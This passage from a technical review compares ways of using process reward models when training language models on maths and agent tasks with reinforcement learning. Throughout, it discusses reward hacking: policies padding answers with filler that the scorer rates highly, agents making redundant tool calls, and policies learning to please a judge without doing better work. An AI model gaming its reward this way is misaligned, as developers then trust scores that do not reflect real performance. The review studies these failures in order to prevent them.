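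Switching to a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and a five-level scale raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 51.3% to 54.7%, but both changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered. PAPO is therefore well protected against wrong answers that the judge scores highly, but much less protected against gradual drift in how correct answers look.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the process reward only when every answer in a group is wrong, since the verifier then cannot rank them. A group with both right and wrong answers gets ordinary GRPO advantages, and a group with only right answers gets no update from the rewards.

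In those groups, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps. The method then normalizes these sums by subtracting their mean over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation.

The experiments show what the gate contributes. The table gives the average of six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Outcome-only GRPO averaged 24.8.

| How the PRM's scores enter the advantage | PRM on every problem | PRM only when all answers are wrong |
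|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's sums, step by step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Even with the crude product, the gate turned a harmful reward into a mildly useful one. VeriGate's method of crediting steps added about one more point. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0 with GRPO to 43.6 with VeriGate. The gains of about 20% and 12% in the paper's abstract correspond to averages of the relative changes on each benchmark, which weight low-scoring tests heavily. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one, and the AMC competition problems supply 2.1 of the 3.0. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, averaged 26.6 on the smaller model without any PRM, so VeriGate's advantage over a better-tuned outcome-only method is even smaller than its advantage over GRPO.

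Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if the policy learns a habit that raises or rescales all the sums on a problem equally. Padding a single rollout doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a problem has two failed rollouts, one with three steps and one with six, and the PRM scores every step 0.8. The first step has a sum of 2.4 and an advantage of 0 in the short rollout, and a sum of 4.8 and an advantage of about +1.8 in the long one. The last step of each rollout has a sum of just 0.8 and an advantage of −1.2, so the update also discourages steps that end a response.

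The same incentive made training collapse at step 25 when Cheng and colleagues summed step scores. In VeriGate, it applies only to problems where every rollout fails, and the verifier takes over again once one succeeds. The runs also limited responses to 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger one, which left little room for padding. A developer training on long responses would have less protection, and could use the minimum rule instead of the sum.

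Another weakness is that the gate relies on the PRM mostly for the hardest problems, where its scores are least trustworthy. Comparing scores from two PRMs gives some idea of the effect. Qwen's PRM, which supplied the training reward, gave an average of 0.51 to responses from the policy trained on the product and 0.20 to those from the VeriGate policy. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which neither policy had trained on, gave them averages of 0.03 and 0.14. The VeriGate policy had therefore adapted less to the specific PRM used in training. But the verifier accepted only 1.7% of the product policy's responses and 1.6% of the VeriGate policy's, so VeriGate's higher *Math-Shepherd* scores did not come with more solved problems.

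### Centring the scores of wrong answers

PROGRS uses the PRM on every problem but removes the average bonus for wrong answers. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, define the advantage as

outcome advantage + λ × process score

where λ sets the weight of the process score. A right rollout keeps its process score unchanged. For a wrong rollout, the method subtracts the mean process score of all the wrong rollouts on the same problem. The process score itself averages the PRM's step scores over blocks of three steps and lowers the result for blocks in which the scores vary a lot.

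In the paper's example, the problem is to find the maximum of a fraction in four variables. The policy's solution assumes all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The solution is tidy, and the PRM gives it 0.736. The other wrong rollouts also scored well, so subtracting the mean over all the wrong rollouts, 0.643, shrinks the bonus to 0.093. Unlike PAPO, PROGRS does not divide the process score by a standard deviation, so a small difference in score remains a small part of the advantage.

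With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight rollouts per problem, the method reached 74.9% on MATH-500. DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO, reached 68.4% with eight rollouts and 69.7% with sixteen. Removing only the centring lowered the method's accuracy to 67.8%, slightly below both DAPO runs, so the process reward helped only when it was centred. On OlympiadBench, the full method scored 35.1%, compared with 30.8% without centring.

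Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted one mean from all rollouts, but they subtract it only from the wrong ones, which does change the average update. Without centring, every wrong rollout gets a positive bonus, which makes wrong answers more likely. Centring removes this effect and also gives right answers a larger lead. If right rollouts have a mean process score of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.64, centring raises the process-score lead from 0.21 to 0.85. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger reward for correctness, which a developer could get without a PRM. Comparing PROGRS with a run that adds a constant bonus to right answers would show how much.

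Another comparison in the paper fits this explanation. With four rollouts per problem, subtracting a single mean from every rollout gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS gave 74.1%.

The results on a 7-billion-parameter policy were less consistent. PROGRS with eight rollouts scored 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the better outcome-only run, but only 57.0% on AMC 2023, against 66.0%. Both gaps are uncertain, especially the one on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

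Centring the scores of wrong answers stops them from gaining as a group. The most fluent wrong answer still gains at the expense of the others, and when all the rollouts fail, the ranking of wrong answers is the only training signal. Right answers keep their full score, so the policy can also raise its reward by adding high-scoring filler to them.

### Choosing which rollouts to train on

A PRM can help choose which rollouts to train on without contributing to the reward. Ye and colleagues' filter, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and discards some before the update. It separates rollouts with right answers from those with wrong answers and keeps the numbers from each group as equal as possible. Among rollouts with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. One version, PROF-Both, also keeps the wrong-answer rollouts with the lowest step scores, while another,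 PROF-Pos, chooses wrong-answer rollouts at random. GRPO then trains on the remaining rollouts using only the outcome reward.

The filter also ranks right answers lower if they have only one step or exceed a set number of steps. This at least prevents a response from being selected because it has a single step or hundreds of steps.

The averages below cover five maths benchmarks with 16 responses per problem.

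| Starting model | GRPO | PROF-Pos | PROF-Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The result for the smallest Qwen model is the most convincing, because PROF-Pos and PROF-Both each beat GRPO on all five benchmarks. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PROF-Pos's whole gain over GRPO comes from AIME24, which has 30 problems, and its other four scores are slightly lower. PROF-Both beat GRPO on four of the five. For Llama, using the PRM to choose which wrong answers to keep reduced accuracy, possibly because the PRM was trained on Qwen's responses. Using it to choose only among right answers seems safer when the PRM and the policy come from different model families.

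PROF still outperformed GRPO with a weaker PRM. When Ye and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, PROF-Pos averaged 51.0 and PROF-Both 50.5 on the larger Qwen model, compared with 49.9 for GRPO. A filtering mistake discards a good rollout or keeps a poor one, but the verifier still determines the direction of the update for each remaining rollout.

The PRM is only a moderately good filter. Discarding the half of the untrained model's correct answers that the PRM ranked lower removed 66% of those Claude had classified as flawed, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with GRPO.

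Ye and colleagues tested whether some of the benefit came from training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they kept that balance but discarded rollouts at random, the results were only slightly better than GRPO's. Ranking right and wrong answers together did worst, because the filter then removed too many wrong answers.

Selection still favors what the PRM scores highly, but more weakly. If confident, wordy solutions always survive the filter and short ones do not, training will reinforce wordy solutions more often. This effect is limited because a padded right answer that survives gets the same outcome reward as a concise one. PROF also cannot help when all rollouts on a problem are right or all are wrong, because the rollouts it keeps then have identical outcome rewards.

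Filtering may not always help. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues discarded rollouts with unstable PRM scores and reached only 63.0% on MATH-500, below their outcome-only runs. Their rule was simpler than PROF's and they used four rollouts per problem, so this result doesn't contradict those above, but it suggests that the gain depends on the rule used to select rollouts.

### Lowering the weight during training

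If a process reward helps early and harms later, its weight can fall to zero in between. Zhao and colleagues tested this on their film-editing agent. They gave each turn the advantage

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage of the turn

with λ starting at 0.5 and falling to zero between updates 20 and 30. The judge's score for a turn, an average of three votes, is compared with the scores for the same turn number in other rollouts on the task.

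This comparison makes the process advantages at each turn number average zero, so a rollout does not collect more on average merely by having more turns. With a fixed weight, the agent still drifted into redundant tool calls and excessive reasoning, and left many of its test runs unfinished. Normalisation cannot correct for a judge that fails to identify plausible but unnecessary tool calls.

Lowering the weight stopped the decline and kept some early benefits, such as the habit of inspecting the footage. Most of the gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, the task of adding sound and transitions to a rough edit.

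The Fine Cut score rose from 0.201 to 0.293, but some of that gain could come from matching how its judge scores rather than from better editing. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the whole Fine Cut score, and it supplied the outcome reward during training as well as grading the final tests, although the films in those tests were new. A program scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing by comparing the agent's work with the real trailer. On these tasks, the decaying process reward improved Narrative Sequencing by at most 0.052 and did not improve Content Selection. Grades from human editors or an unrelated model would help to show how much of the Fine Cut gain is better editing.

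The decay schedule also has to suit the training run. With the fixed weight, outcome scores began to fall after update 30, just when the decaying weight reached zero. A developer with a new task does not know in advance when scores will begin to fall. Lowering the weight when held-out accuracy stops rising would avoid having to guess, but it requires measuring accuracy throughout training.

Once the weight is zero, the process reward can no longer reinforce an exploit. An exploit the policy has already learned will disappear only if it lowers the outcome reward, so harmless padding could remain.

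### Changing the scorer

The remedies so far accept that the scorer makes mistakes and restrict their effect. The alternative is a scorer that is harder to fool.

*ScalePRM* trained 14-billion-parameter generative PRMs without human labels or known answers. In about 64,000 solutions, Qwen3-32B checked every step 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether the step was correct. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the votes. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

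The successful runs used as the reward only the final yes-or-no verdict that the PRM gave after going through the steps, and they also applied the format rules that block appended problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only, before reinforcement learning | 34.5 |
| + verifier with known answers | 43.9 |
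| + PRM that marks steps without giving reasons | 44.1 |
| + PRM that writes out its reasons | 47.4 |

Accuracy was higher with the last PRM than with the verifier on all six benchmarks. A control run with coin-flip rewards did not improve, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards.

Surprisingly, the learned scorer worked better as a reward than checking against the known answers. One reason could be that it gives no credit for right answers with bad reasoning. Another could be that it passes on knowledge from a larger model, since a 32-billion-parameter model produced its training labels and the policy had only 7 billion parameters. The comparison does not separate these explanations. A run that combined the same PRM with the verifier, for instance through PAPO's rule, would show whether the known answers still help.

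The format rules stop one known trick, but no part of the reward checks the answer against an outside source. If the policy finds a kind of wrong solution that the PRM accepts, the reward will not discourage it.

Another way to improve the scorer is to keep training it during the run, as Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards does with the verifier's results on new rollouts. If a certain kind of filler starts to appear more often in wrong responses than in right ones, the next update can lower the score that filler receives. The verifier's results don't train the scorer to penalise filler that is equally common in both.

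Ye and colleagues object that scorers trained this way do not score individual steps accurately, because they learn only from outcomes. *ScalePRM* lists an average accuracy of 43.6% for a model trained with implicit rewards, close to the 43.9% of its own run with a verifier. This comparison does not settle the objection, because *ScalePRM* took the 43.6% from the implicit-reward project's paper, so the two runs differ in more than the scorer.

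### Cost and known answers

The methods differ in how much extra computation they need, and in whether they work without known answers.

| Method | Extra work during training | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | A judge reads every right rollout | Needed for every problem |
| VeriGate | A PRM scores rollouts when all are wrong | Needed for every problem |
| PROGRS | A PRM scores every rollout | Needed for every problem |
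| PROF | Extra rollouts, all scored by a PRM | Needed for every problem |
| Decaying weight | A judge scores every turn until the weight is zero | Needed unless a judge grades the outcome |
| *ScalePRM* | A PRM writes a critique of every rollout | Not needed |

A written judgement takes much more compute than a score. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on two GPUs alongside the eight that trained the policy. The 120-billion-parameter judge needed eight GPUs of its own and handled about 9.4 responses per second. Each update used 1,024 rollouts, so judging all of them would take nearly two minutes. Judging only the correct responses takes roughly 60% of that time.

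Comparisons that count only rollouts can hide the compute used by the PRM. PROGRS with eight rollouts did better on most benchmarks than outcome-only training with sixteen, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues note that their efficiency figures do not fully include the PRM, which can greatly increase the compute needed for training. Ye and colleagues included it by estimating total compute as the compute for generating rollouts, plus three times the compute for training on them, plus the compute for the PRM. With the same total compute, PROF was almost 2 points more accurate than GRPO. Its advantage was largest on the problems that the untrained model never solved.

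The first four methods need an answer for every problem, which limits them to tasks such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Having answers for only some problems may sometimes be enough. A tenth of the answers was enough in Cheng and colleagues' main mixed runs, and Rentschler and Roberts saw only a slight decline with 1%. A developer could apply PAPO or VeriGate to the problems with answers and not use the PRM on the rest, but the policy would then learn nothing from most of its data.

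Of the examples here, *ScalePRM* and Fine Cut come closest to training on tasks with no checkable answer. By the end of training, the policy in both was learning from a model's judgement alone. *ScalePRM* could still measure success independently, because its test problems had known answers. Film editing has no such measure, so the results can't distinguish a policy that learned to edit from one that learned to get high scores from its judge.

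The gains for PAPO, VeriGate, PROGRS, PROF, the decaying weight and *ScalePRM* were all reported by the teams that developed them. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compared PROGRS with PROF, they copied PROF's scores from its paper and described the comparison as only indicative. The minimum rule has had a somewhat stronger test, because Ding and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method and still found it 1.6 to 3 points better than outcome-only GRPO. Most of the policies were Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so a method could appear to work generally in all of these papers even if it depends on how Qwen writes.
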